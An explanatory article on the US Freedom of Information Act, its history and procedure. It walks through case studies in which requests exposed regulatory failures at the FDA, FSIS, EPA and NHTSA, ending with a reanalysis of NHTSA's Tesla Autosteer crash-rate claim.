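# Freedom of Information Act Requests as a Tool for Uncovering Regulatory Failure, and Their Limits

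## What the Act requires and how a request works

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a United States federal law, gives any person the right to request records from federal agencies. An agency must release the requested records it holds, except for material that falls under one of nine exemptions, and a requester can challenge a refusal in court. Businesses, law firms and private individuals make most of the requests. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups make fewer, but some use them to find out whether a regulator, an agency responsible for keeping a product or industry safe, has done its job.

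### Origins and amendments

Before 1966, the public information section of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies work, let agencies withhold records "in the public interest" or for good cause. It gave requesters no way to challenge a refusal in court. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), a legal overview written for Congress, quotes the drafters' complaint that the section had become "the major statutory excuse" for secrecy.

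John Moss, a Democratic congressman from California, had been holding hearings on the problem since 1955. *Freedom of Information at 40* (Blanton, 2006), which draws on papers in President Lyndon Johnson's library, reports that all 27 agencies that testified on Moss's bill opposed it. Johnson signed the bill on 4 July 1966 but refused to hold a ceremony. The draft press statement mentioned the public's right to scrutinise officials' decisions, policies and mistakes, but that line was cut on the morning of the signing after Johnson and his press secretary spoke by telephone.

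Congress amended the Act eight times between 1974 and 2016, by the count of the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act Turns Fifty & Is Revised* (2016). Four of those rounds did most to shape the present law:

- **1974.** After Watergate, Congress strengthened review by the courts, narrowed some exemptions, limited fees and set a ten-day deadline, as the National Security Archive's *The FOIA and President Gerald Ford* recounts; President Ford vetoed the bill, and the two houses overrode him by 371 to 31 and 65 to 27, on the figures of the National Security Archive (2004).
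- **1996.** Congress brought in electronic records and online publication, and lengthened the deadline to 20 working days.
- **2007.** These amendments left the nine exemptions alone, as the Department of Justice's *Congress Passes Amendments to the FOIA* (2008) points out, and dealt with procedure: tracking numbers, lost fees for agencies that answer late, and a mediation office called the Office of Government Information Services.
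- **2016.** Congress wrote the foreseeable harm standard into the statute, so that an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees harm from release or if another law forbids release.

The 2016 amendments also limited the deliberative process privilege, which protects the advice and debate that precede an agency's decision, to 25 years. The Department of Justice's *OIP Summary of the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016* lists several smaller changes, including a requirement that agencies post online any record requested three or more times.

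### What the Act covers

Anyone, including foreigners and companies, may make a request without giving a reason. The right covers only agency records, which are documents or data files that a covered agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request is made. Barczewski takes this test from a 1989 Supreme Court ruling.

If a manufacturer sends its regulator a laboratory study, the study becomes an agency record because the agency has "obtained" it, though an exemption may still protect it. A requester cannot use the Act to get a study that the regulator could have demanded but never did. The Act also does not require an agency to write anything new, so someone who asks why an agency did nothing about a hazard has a right only to existing documents, not to an explanation.

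The U.S. Code exempts nine kinds of material:

1. Properly classified information on national defence or foreign policy.
2. Internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another statute specifically exempts.
4. Trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company or person.
5. Memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in litigation could not get, including those under the deliberative process privilege.
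6. Personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy.
7. Law enforcement records, where release would cause one of six listed harms, such as interference with proceedings.
8. Reports on the examination or condition of banks and other financial institutions.
9. Geological and geophysical data about wells.

These exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. Exemptions 4, 5 and 7 tend to matter most to anyone investigating a regulator, because a regulator's files consist largely of company data, staff advice and investigation records.

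The Act covers only the federal executive branch. Every US state has its own public records law, as the Department of Justice's *About the FOIA* notes, and requests for state or local records must be made under those laws. Sweden and Finland had such laws before the United States did, and Blanton counted more than 60 other countries with similar ones by 2006. More than one law can apply to records about the same event. After a driverless car operated by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, reporters asked the federal car-safety regulator for its emails with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. California's own law offered another way to request the same emails.

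### One request, step by step

That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose published *Requests Report* for fiscal 2024 logs the wording of each request it received. In an entry for 18 December 2023, for example, the requester asked for all electronic communication between NHTSA and Tesla officials about investigation EA22-002 and recall 23V-838, from 1 October to 15 December of that year. The report doesn't list outcomes, but the statute sets the steps that such a request must go through.

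The requester first chose what kind of record to seek. Emails between a regulator and a company can show what each told the other and when, but they are less useful for checking a statistic. Eight days later, another requester asked instead for the records on each of the 956 crashes that NHTSA had reviewed in the same investigation.

The Act also requires a request that "reasonably describes" the records. A House committee explained in 1974 that this means enough detail for an employee who knows the subject to find them with reasonable effort. The Tesla request meets this standard well because it names the two parties, the files and the dates. Another request in the same log, for all information on "Vehicle Accident Data", is much vaguer. Agencies can also apply the standard unreasonably. *FOIA Is Broken* (2016), a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform staff report based largely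 on requesters' complaints, describes a State Department refusal to search for a contract by the contractor's name. The department suggested finding the contract number in a database known for its errors, so the requester could hardly be sure of the number without already having the contract.

Fees depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay for search, review and copying. News organisations and educational or non-commercial scientific institutions pay only for copying, and their first 100 pages are free. Everyone else pays for copying on the same terms and for search time beyond two hours. An agency must waive or reduce the fee if release is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of government and does not mainly serve the requester's commercial interest. Agencies collected about $2.5 million in fees in fiscal 2025, or 0.38% of what they spent on FOIA, according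 to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Fees can still be high enough to block a single request. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform found that the Drug Enforcement Administration had charged one requester nearly $1.5 million.

The agency then searches for the requested records. Courts ask whether the search was "reasonably calculated" to uncover all relevant documents, so an agency can pass the test even if it misses one. In 2016, a federal appeals court held that an agency cannot refuse to search for work emails just because an official kept them in a private account.

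Reviewers read the records the search found and decide, passage by passage, whether an exemption applies and whether release would cause foreseeable harm. With the Tesla emails, they would look for confidential business information, private individuals' names and, if the investigation was still open, anything that could interfere with it. They also consult any other agency that has a stake in a document, which happened 8,117 times across the government in fiscal 2025.

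After the review, the agency redacts the exempt parts of a document and releases the rest, called the segregable information. It may not withhold a whole document because part of it is exempt. It must also mark how much it removed and under which exemption, at the place of the deletion if possible. In NHTSA's log, for example, the mark "(b)(6)", for the privacy exemption, covers the dates and places of many individual crashes.

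The statute gives the agency 20 working days to decide on a request, or 30 in unusual circumstances such as a very large volume of records. By then the agency must at least tell the requester which documents it will produce and which exemptions it will claim. It only has to release the records themselves "promptly", and in practice many requesters wait months or years.

A requester who gets an unsatisfactory answer has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who then has 20 working days to decide. The requester can also ask the Office of Government Information Services to mediate. Agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal 2025, 59% more than the year before but still only about 2% of the number of requests they processed. If an agency misses its deadline for answering a request, the requester can sue without appealing first.

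### What came of requests in fiscal 2025

Agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, a record, and 60% of them went to the Department of Homeland Security. They processed 1,635,055. The Department of Justice breaks those down as follows, with the smaller categories added together in the last row:

| Outcome | Share of requests processed |
|---|---|
| Granted in full | 9.54% |
| Granted in part | 37.74% |
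| Denied in full under exemptions | 3.17% |
| No records found | 29.73% |
| Improper request | 8.04% |
| Duplicate request | 3.24% |
| Withdrawn, referred, fee problems and other reasons | 8.54% |

The department also gives a higher figure, that 93.72% of requests led to a full or partial release. Both figures are correct, but the higher one counts only the 824,767 requests in which an agency decided whether to release or withhold records. Those releases make up about 47% of all the requests that agencies closed.

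House staff made this objection in 2016 to an earlier headline figure of 91%, and put the share of requesters who received everything they asked for at 28%. The comparable share is now under 10%. The drop may partly reflect a sharp decline in openness, but Homeland Security's share of all requests has also grown, from a little over 40% in fiscal 2014 to 60%, so the average now reflects one department's files even more.

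The figures on exemptions are also a poor guide to what a requester would encounter at a car, drug or chemical regulator. The two privacy provisions, Exemptions 6 and 7(C), made up 61% of all exemption citations, while Exemption 5 made up about 6% and Exemption 4 under 1%.

Some of the 29.73% with no records were probably sent to the wrong agency. NHTSA's log for fiscal 2024 lists many requests for traffic-camera footage and local police reports, which a federal car regulator is unlikely to have. An agency may also honestly report "no records" because the request described them poorly or the search missed them. Sometimes the agency never did the work that would have produced a record, which is a finding in its own right if the requester can rule out the other explanations.

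### Three forms of regulatory failure

Regulatory failure means that a regulator missed a danger within its remit, did not act on one it knew about, or did not describe one truthfully to the public. Each kind of failure leaves different records, so it helps to decide early which kind a request is meant to investigate.

| Form of failure | Records that can show it |
|---|---|
| The agency did not know | Inspection schedules and reports with long gaps; complaint databases that nobody analysed; correspondence in which the agency never asked a company for data |
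| It knew and did not act | Staff risk reviews; inspection reports that repeat the same finding; letters in which a company disclosed the problem |
| It told the public something its records do not support | The raw data behind a published claim; the calculations; drafts and emails about the announcement |

Ignorance is the hardest of these to document because the Act covers only records that an agency has, and an agency that never looked into a problem has few. The best evidence is often indirect. For instance, a complaint database may hold hundreds of entries about one fault while the agency has no record of analyzing them. Whether that agency "knew" about the fault is debatable, because it had the information but perhaps nobody with any responsibility had read it.

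A misleading public claim is in one respect the easiest to test, because anyone with the raw data can redo the calculation. But to find out whether officials knew the claim was wrong, the requester needs the emails and drafts, and Exemption 5 covers many of those.

### Finding out what to ask for

All of this assumes that the requester knows a record exists, which outsiders usually don't. Much of the skill in using the Act is finding out which records exist.

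Published request logs are one place to start, because they show what other people asked for and how they worded it. In NHTSA's log, experienced requesters cite file numbers. A safety consultancy asked for everything submitted to or from the agency in defect investigation PE16-015, with the dates it opened and closed. Another requester cited three investigation numbers and a recall number for a series of Jeep fuel-tank fires. A newcomer can copy the format, or ask the agency for whatever it released to the earlier requester.

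Requesters can also find leads in agencies' own public documents. When a report cites an internal analysis, or gives a total without the cases behind it, readers can infer that a file exists and roughly what to call it. The request for the 956 crash records followed this pattern. The U.S. Code also requires every agency to publish an index of its major information systems, which names the databases. One persistent requester in the NHTSA log even asked for the home page and site map of the agency's intranet.

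Some requests begin with a tip from agency employees. *A FOIA Delayed Is a FOIA Denied* (2018), by Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that works on behalf of government staff, explains that employees tell the group which documents to request, so they don't need to leak them. The employee's role stays hidden, and the group gets an official copy whose authenticity the agency can hardly dispute. But PEER admits that agencies are reluctant to release these documents for the same reasons that staff want them released.

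Released records lead on to others. An email mentions an attachment, a memo cites an earlier memo, and the requester files again.

### Proving that an agency knew and did not act

Proving that a regulator ignored a danger takes more than an alarming sentence in a document. It requires a dated record of the danger and evidence that someone with authority received it, that the agency had a power it could have used, and that the agency did not use that power.

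Suppose an engineer at a car regulator writes a memo about brake failures in a certain van, and the regulator does nothing until a fatal crash the following year. To show that the regulator failed to act on a known danger, the memo must be dated early enough before the crash for the agency to have done something, so an undated draft isn't enough. The memo must also have reached someone who could act on it. If it stayed in the engineer's own folder, the agency failed to communicate internally, which may be just as serious but is a different charge. Distribution lists, email headers and meeting agendas are therefore worth requesting along with the memo.

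An agency's powers are usually set out in a public statute rather than in the released files. A regulator that could have demanded data, opened an investigation or ordered a recall should be judged differently from one that could only write a letter. Critics sometimes fail to check the statute and then blame an agency for a gap that Congress left in its powers.

Inaction is the hardest to establish because it requires proving a negative. A requester can ask for every information demand, warning letter and enforcement action about the van between the two dates, and the agency may reply that no records exist. Because searches can miss records, that reply only suggests inaction. The evidence is much stronger if public recall lists and enforcement dockets also show nothing for the period, and if the agency, when asked directly, cannot name any action it took.

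Even then, the agency may have had reasons for not acting on the warning. Its staff may have thought the evidence was too weak, or they may have been busy with a worse defect in a more common vehicle. Exemption 5 can protect a memo explaining that reasoning, so a requester may receive the warning without learning why the agency set it aside.

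## Records showing that an agency knew of a danger and did not act

Two of the best-documented cases of this kind involve the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for people and farm animals. In both, FDA staff wrote down serious doubts about a product years before the public learned of them. It is harder to tell from the files whether the FDA had a good reason for doing so little in response.

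### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers have long mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster or to prevent disease in crowded barns. The practice can breed resistant bacteria that infect people. According to Food Safety News' *NRDC Analysis of FDA Documents Finds Livestock Antibiotics 'High Risk' to Humans*, the FDA concluded in 1977 that using penicillin and tetracyclines this way was not safe. The agency proposed to withdraw its approval but never did.

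Decades later, the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked the FDA for its safety reviews of these products. The agency released nothing until NRDC sued. The documents cover 30 additives that FDA scientists reviewed between 2001 and 2010. NRDC's *Playing Chicken with Antibiotics* reports that the reviewers rated 18 of the 30 "high risk" for exposing people to resistant bacteria through food and had too little data to rate the other 12. At least 26 didn't meet even the FDA's 1973 safety standards. NRDC's 2014 press release, *Newly Disclosed Documents Show FDA Allows Livestock Antibiotics Use Despite "High Risk"*, gives 29 instead, so "at least 26" is the safer figure.

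Reviewers estimated the "high risk" rating from the studies on file, not from a count of people who had fallen ill. Such a count would be very hard to make because doctors can seldom trace a resistant infection to one brand of pig feed.

The file on one additive, a penicillin product for pigs, chickens and turkeys, suggests that people above the reviewers knew of the danger. NRDC's *(Continued) FDA Plays Chicken with Antibiotics* traces the product's history. Two of the studies that the manufacturer submitted in response to the 1973 rules found that animals on the penicillin feed carried more *E. coli* resistant to other antibiotics. In 2003, FDA scientists concluded that the product had never met the 1973 criteria, and they estimated that it posed a high risk under the agency's newer guidelines. The following year, the FDA sent the manufacturer a letter setting out these concerns. The letter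 is better evidence than the review that the agency knew, because it went out in the agency's name. NRDC found no new evidence from the company in the file and no step by the FDA to withdraw approval.

The FDA also had the power to withdraw approvals, and had proposed doing so in 1977. NRDC won two court orders in 2012 requiring the agency to act, but a federal appeals court reversed them in July 2014, ruling that the law leaves it to the FDA whether to begin or continue withdrawal proceedings.

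In response to the disclosure, the FDA said it had considered the reviews and chosen a strategy that would "more broadly address the concerns". In December 2013 it had asked manufacturers to voluntarily stop selling medically important antibiotics for growth promotion, a plan NRDC called "loophole-laden". The FDA's reasoning has some merit, since withdrawing approvals one product at a time could have meant a contested hearing for each, and the 30 additives were only some of the drugs at issue. But that reasoning doesn't explain why nine years passed between the letter to the penicillin manufacturer and the voluntary plan.

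The plan took full effect in January 2017. According to the FDA's annual sales reports, sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals were 33% lower in 2017 than in 2016. Sales rose 9% in 2018 but were still 38% below their 2015 peak. The drop was much larger than NRDC had predicted, although farmers could still use the drugs to prevent disease if a veterinarian authorised it. NRDC's earlier lawsuits may have prompted the plan, but the publicity around its analysis can't have, because the FDA announced the plan a month before NRDC published the analysis.

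### Fast-acting fentanyl

FDA staff reviewed most of the feed additives once and then largely left them alone. With fast-acting fentanyl, the agency received new evidence every year and responded in writing, so it is much easier to tell when it knew of the danger.

Transmucosal fentanyl products are tablets, lozenges and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden surges of pain in cancer patients already tolerant to opioids. In a patient without that tolerance, any dose can cause fatal breathing failure. From March 2012 the FDA therefore required a restrictive programme. *Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013) describes it in detail. Prescribers had to pass a knowledge test, pharmacies had to enrol, and patients had to sign an agreement with their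 doctor. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly and regularly sent the FDA assessments of how well it was working.

For their 2019 study, *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, Rollman, Heyward and colleagues used FOIA to obtain those assessments, the FDA's evaluations of them and its letters to the companies. The request took years and the help of lawyers, according to Popular Science's *Doctors have been overprescribing fentanyl for years*. The FDA released 3,812 pages in January 2018, and the researchers obtained another 1,065 by appealing against its redactions. At least two people independently reviewed each document. The researchers ran no new statistics, so the companies or the FDA already had every figure in the study.

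The companies measured success partly through surveys, and after a year, 87% of the prescribers surveyed knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients without opioid tolerance. But the companies paid prescribers $125 to take part and closed each survey at about 300 responses. Across five surveys, only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted answered before the cut-off.

Insurance claims gave very different results because they recorded what doctors prescribed rather than what they knew. Of 25,322 patients who received the drugs, 12,916 (51%) had no recent opioid prescription large enough to make them tolerant. In the fourth-year survey, 106 of 310 prescribers (34%) also reported another unapproved use, giving the drugs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic pain unrelated to cancer.

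The FDA's reaction, as Rollman and colleagues reconstruct it, was mostly to ask for more information:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | The FDA asks the companies to track doctors who prescribe to patients without tolerance |
| August 2015 | The FDA asks for an analysis of insurance claims |
| December 2015 | The companies report that 51% of patients lacked tolerance |
| November 2016 | The FDA asks for a more detailed analysis of each product |
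| December 2016 | The fifth-year assessment; a supplement to it gives 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product |
| December 2017 | The FDA concludes that the programme "is not meeting its overall goal" and asks the companies to check their method |

This is very strong evidence that the agency knew. The officials who evaluated the programme received the figures, commented on them and eventually agreed that it was failing. They also had the power to change it. The programme's rules let the companies suspend or expel doctors who prescribed to patients without opioid tolerance. The companies reported no such prescribing and expelled nobody, although their own claims data from the same years indicated thousands of cases. One early change loosened the rules. After complaints from the companies and some doctors, the FDA replaced the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant" on the agreement form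 with one in which the signer only confirmed understanding what tolerance means.

The FDA had reasons for caution. Pergolizzi and colleagues point out that the law requires it to make sure such programmes don't unduly restrict patients' access to medicines. An overly strict rule also harms a cancer patient in severe pain. Rollman and colleagues concede that they did not weigh this burden, and that redacted safety data or unwritten advice might make the FDA's decisions look more reasonable.

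A second study, *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019), analysed 99,601 fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions that Medicare's drug plans covered from 2010 to 2014. One of the researchers worked at the FDA. They projected the trend from the months before the programme forward and compared it with what happened. Prescribing fell by 27% when the programme started, but began to climb about a year later and returned to near its old level. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share dropped by roughly a fifth at the start and kept falling.

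So the programme seems to have achieved part of its main aim, at least among Medicare patients. The gap between 30% and the companies' 51% exists partly because the two analyses defined tolerance differently. The companies looked for a sufficient opioid supply immediately before the fentanyl prescription, while Fleischman and colleagues looked back as far as 90 days and counted patients as tolerant if they reached the threshold over any of several periods. This difference makes the FDA's request to check the method look less like stalling. Some of the blame for the rebound in prescribing may also belong to the manufacturer of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose use rose at the same time. By then, the company was facing reports of aggressive and possibly illegal marketing.

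The FDA can't easily defend how late it asked for claims data. It waited more than three years to request any, and its responses generally took another eight to ten months. In the five years of documents, it never asked the companies to count how many patients had no cancer. Fleischman and colleagues did that count with Medicare claims and found that 72% of the prescriptions went to people with no cancer diagnosis that year.

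The researchers received the first documents nearly six years into the programme, a month after the FDA had concluded that the programme was failing. By then many patients had faced the risk, though the released files don't show how many were harmed. The researchers submitted early findings to a meeting of FDA advisers in August 2018. The advisers acknowledged that unapproved prescribing appeared common and recommended more claims analysis and better training. The FDA approved a tighter programme in December 2020, though it could have asked for something similar years earlier. Under the new programme, doctors must document a patient's tolerance with each outpatient prescription.

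### The Boar's Head listeria outbreak

In the summer of 2024, investigators traced a listeria outbreak to liverwurst from a plant in Jarratt, Virginia, run by the deli-meat company Boar's Head. Listeria is a bacterium that grows even in a refrigerator, so it is particularly dangerous in food that people eat without cooking. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, regulated the plant. Its *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people fell ill, of whom 60 were hospitalized and 10 died.

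Reporters obtained the plant's inspection records through FOIA that August, after at least nine people had died. ABC News' *Boar's Head plant linked to deadly outbreak broke food safety rules* reports that inspectors had logged 69 violations in a year and described flies going in and out of pickle vats, black mould on a ceiling and blood on the floor. The repeated problems are more damning than any single entry. Beach (2026), in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak*, lists nine dates between February and July 2024 on which inspectors found old product residue on equipment or other surfaces before the day's work began.

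The inspectors who wrote these entries worked for the state of Virginia, which inspected the plant on the federal government's behalf. This does not excuse FSIS, because the inspectors entered their findings in a federal database. FSIS also had an automated system that listed plants with high violation rates each month, and district offices used the list to decide which plants to examine more closely. FSIS does not say in its review whether Jarratt ever appeared on that list. A requester could ask for the monthly lists to help find out whether a federal official with the authority to step in had seen the pattern.

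Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents food-poisoning victims and so is not neutral, has collected much of the other evidence that federal staff knew of the danger. Marler (2026) writes in *I Asked USDA Where the Boar's Head Criminal Investigation Stands* that federal inspectors warned of an "imminent threat to public health" at Jarratt in 2022. But a federal food safety assessment of the plant from the same year, quoted in Marler's *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*, reached a much milder conclusion. It recommended recording the violations and ended, "No follow up visit is necessary." If that was the considered view of the people FSIS sent to assess the plant, the failure was at least partly one of judgement, because they had looked at the problem and decided it could wait.

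FSIS could stop production by suspending inspection, since a plant can't sell meat without it. Federal reports listed no enforcement action against Boar's Head from January to March 2024, the latest period available when the violations became public. On 25 July, Maryland health officials found listeria in an unopened package of liverwurst, and FSIS suspended inspection of the production line that day. It extended the suspension to the whole plant on 29 July, after genetic tests matched the sample to the outbreak. Boar's Head then expanded its recall to more than 7 million pounds of meat.

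The agency replied in August 2024 that Boar's Head had taken "corrective actions in keeping with FSIS regulations" whenever inspectors found a problem. The inspection records also contained no positive listeria tests, even though FSIS had tested finished products from Jarratt every month, its highest routine frequency. When its investigators took 81 samples at the plant in late July 2024, all 20 product samples were negative. The only positive was a swab from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas.

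Jarratt relied on sanitation alone to control listeria, while other plants treat the product after cooking or add something that slows the bacteria's growth. Because Jarratt had no such backup, its repeated sanitation violations meant that its only safeguard was failing. An official who saw only those product tests might still reasonably have thought the plant was dirty but not dangerous. FSIS conceded in its review that the records indicated a pattern of conditions that raised the risk of contamination, and that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise such patterns.

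In January 2025, FSIS gave the Associated Press and other news organisations more records, on Boar's Head plants in Indiana, Arkansas and Petersburg, Virginia. *USDA inspectors found insects, slime and 'general filth' at Boar's Head plants* (Aleccia, 2025) reports residue, mould, insects and dripping condensation there over roughly six years. Records from a fourth plant, in Michigan, did not have similar problems. The company replied that the violations "do not meet our high standards". In August 2025, CBS News carried another Associated Press report, on inspections from January to July of that year, which had found the same kinds of problems at the three plants even after the publicity. These plants were still operating, so the records came out while someone could still act on them. The records don't show that anyone fell ill from the plants' products, and many dirty plants never cause an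 outbreak.

In a report dated 22 October 2024, FSIS recorded no consumer complaints about the Jarratt plant for the past year, according to Beach. That is hard to reconcile with the outbreak, which had been national news for three months by then.

The released records helped to start an official inquiry. Blumenthal (2024), a US senator, cited them in a letter asking the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate how the department had handled the plant. The inspector general had opened a review by October 2024, according to Henderson's *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation* (2024), but appears to have published no findings since. The Justice Department was also considering criminal charges. In June 2026, Marler asked FSIS for any records it had exchanged with the Justice Department about the company. FSIS's *Final Response for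 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2026) came with 78 pages, and Marler found nothing in them about either inquiry.

The Jarratt plant reopened in February 2026. FSIS took over its inspections from the state and promised 90 days of closer monitoring, according to Food Safety Magazine. Beach (2026) reports in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* that from early 2027, inspectors nationwide will also take four surface swabs whenever they collect a sample of ready-to-eat meat. The swabs address the gap that product tests had left at Jarratt, although FSIS has not published the results of its pilot.

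### The PFAS emails

Inspection logs and scientific reviews record what an agency's staff saw, but seldom what senior officials thought about it. Emails from 2018 do show senior officials' thinking about PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. PFAS have contaminated drinking water in many parts of the United States, especially near military bases.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a science advocacy group, got the emails by suing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under FOIA. UCS was apparently seeking information about the EPA's plans to limit which science it uses in health decisions, so it may have found the PFAS messages by accident. According to the campaign group EWG, the messages were among 24,000 EPA emails.

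The study at issue came from the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal health agency that assesses hazardous chemicals but does not regulate water. The EPA's advisory level for two of the most common PFAS was 70 parts per trillion in drinking water (PFAS Project, *EPA's safe PFAS level is 6 times too high, blocked report says*, 2018). ATSDR was about to propose a safe level of about 12 parts per trillion, roughly six times lower.

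On 30 January 2018, James Herz, a political appointee at the White House budget office, forwarded a message from an unidentified White House aide to the EPA's top financial officer. *White House, EPA stall PFAS pollution study* (2018), PFAS Project's repost of a Politico report, quotes the aide's prediction that the reaction to the numbers would be "huge" and the impact on the EPA and the Defense Department "extremely painful". The aide complained that ATSDR could not be made to see the "potential public relations nightmare". The Week's *EPA, White House apparently buried an HHS report on dangerous toxins* also names Ryan Jackson, chief of staff to the EPA's administrator, in its account of the emails.

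The emails leave little doubt that people near the top of the EPA and at the White House knew what the study would conclude, but they are weaker evidence of what those people did about it. The passages that reporters quoted express alarm and frustration, and the aide's complaint suggests that ATSDR was resisting. UCS's *White House Try to Cover Up Chemical Health Assessment* states without qualification that the administration stopped publication. That is a reasonable inference, because the study was still unpublished in May and the health department had no plan to release it, but it rests more on the sequence of events than on any quoted order to hold the study back.

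The EPA said in its defence that it needed time to coordinate its response with states, local authorities and Congress, according to *EPA Halted Publication of Research About Chemical Pollutants*, a Slate report. Some delay would have been sensible. If two federal agencies suddenly gave safe levels that differed sixfold, a town with 40 parts per trillion in its water would not know whether to shut its wells. But it is harder to believe that coordination was the only reason, because the aide wrote about bad publicity and the pain it would cause two agencies, and more than three months had passed since the study was finished.

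Politico published its story in mid-May, and members of both parties in Congress demanded the study. ATSDR released a draft on 20 June (UCS, *HHS Finally Releases Chemical Study Trump Administration Hoped to Suppress*, 2018). PFAS had already been in people's water for years, so the emails came too late to prevent that exposure. But they came out less than four months after the aide's message, while the decision to withhold the study could still be reversed. In April 2024, the EPA set its first enforceable limits for the two chemicals, at 4 parts per trillion each.

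## Checking an agency's public claims against its own data

When an agency publishes a statistic, a requester can check it directly against the agency's data rather than infer what officials did from their emails, as readers had to in the PFAS case. The best-documented check was of a claim that NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, made about Tesla's driver-assistance software.

### The 40% claim

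On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot controls the car's speed, and a component called Autosteer keeps it in its lane, but the driver must stay attentive. NHTSA opened an investigation that June and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect.

The closing report, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), included a chart of crash rates before and after the cars received Autosteer. The agency counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, and wrote that the rate had "dropped by almost 40 percent". It warned in a footnote that the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. NHTSA did not publish the number of crashes or miles.

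Few people noticed the footnote. Fortune (2017) said the data supported Elon Musk's view that Autopilot was preventing accidents and saving lives. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the 40% sentence the same day. Tesla cited the figure again after another driver died while using Autopilot in March 2018.

NHTSA backed away from the claim that May, calling its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness" of Autosteer, according to Insurance Journal (2018). The agency had only wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further. That is a sensible check in a defect investigation, but NHTSA had left the stronger claim uncorrected for more than 15 months and still hadn't released the data.

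### The request and the lawsuit

On 24 February 2017, Randy Whitfield, a statistician who runs a small Maryland company called Quality Control Systems, asked NHTSA for the mileage and airbag figures that Tesla had supplied, along with any formulas, adjustments or other methods it had used. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) recounts what followed. NHTSA promised a response by 14 April and then went silent. The company sued on 28 June, and NHTSA refused the request more than three weeks later, arguing that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm".

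The agency relied on Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that often works with Whitfield, reports that on 30 September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule for either side yet, but doubted that either exemption applied. The NHTSA official seemed to have performed "a straightforward mathematical calculation", dividing airbag deployments by miles, so it was hard to see any deliberation that Exemption 5 would protect.

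NHTSA then withdrew the confidential status it had granted Tesla and released the data on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request. Whitfield had reason to persist, because NHTSA had won none of the nine concluded FOIA lawsuits that ISHN, a safety trade magazine, tallied.

### Redoing the arithmetic

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. NHTSA's own totals, rounded, give:

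- **Before Autosteer:** 86 deployments ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles
- **After Autosteer:** 192 deployments ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

The second rate is 39% lower than the first, so NHTSA had divided correctly. The mistake was in how it counted the miles.

To divide a car's mileage into miles driven before and after Autosteer was installed, an analyst needs the odometer reading at installation. NHTSA asked Tesla for that reading, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the next one after it instead. If the two match, the mileage at installation is known. For many cars the two were far apart or at least one was missing, and NHTSA treated the miles it couldn't assign as if nobody had driven them.

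If a car had no mileage reading from before Autosteer was installed, a first reading of 10,000 miles afterwards and a final reading of 16,000, NHTSA would count 6,000 miles "after" installation and none "before". Yet the car may have covered most of its first 10,000 miles without Autosteer. If its airbag had deployed during that time, NHTSA would have counted the crash but not the miles.

Quality Control Systems sorted all 43,781 cars by how complete their readings were:

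| Readings available | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before (millions) | Deployments after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings on both sides, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading, so NHTSA apparently assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
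| Other incomplete records | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |

The number in the last row is negative because NHTSA's spreadsheet subtracted the odometer reading at installation from zero for eleven cars that had no final reading. This hardly affects the result, but it suggests that nobody had checked the file closely.

The zeros in the "miles before" column matter much more. Eighteen of the 86 early deployments happened in cars for which NHTSA counted no early miles, which pushed up the "before" rate. Leaving out those two groups of cars and the 135 anomalous records shrinks the 39% drop to about 11%.

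Even the 11% drop depends on cars whose two readings were far apart. The gaps total roughly 59 million miles, 2.6 times the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for those cars. Nobody knows how many of those miles belong in the "before" period and how many in the "after" period. Splitting them evenly, which is only a guess, would turn the 11% drop into a rise of about 4%.

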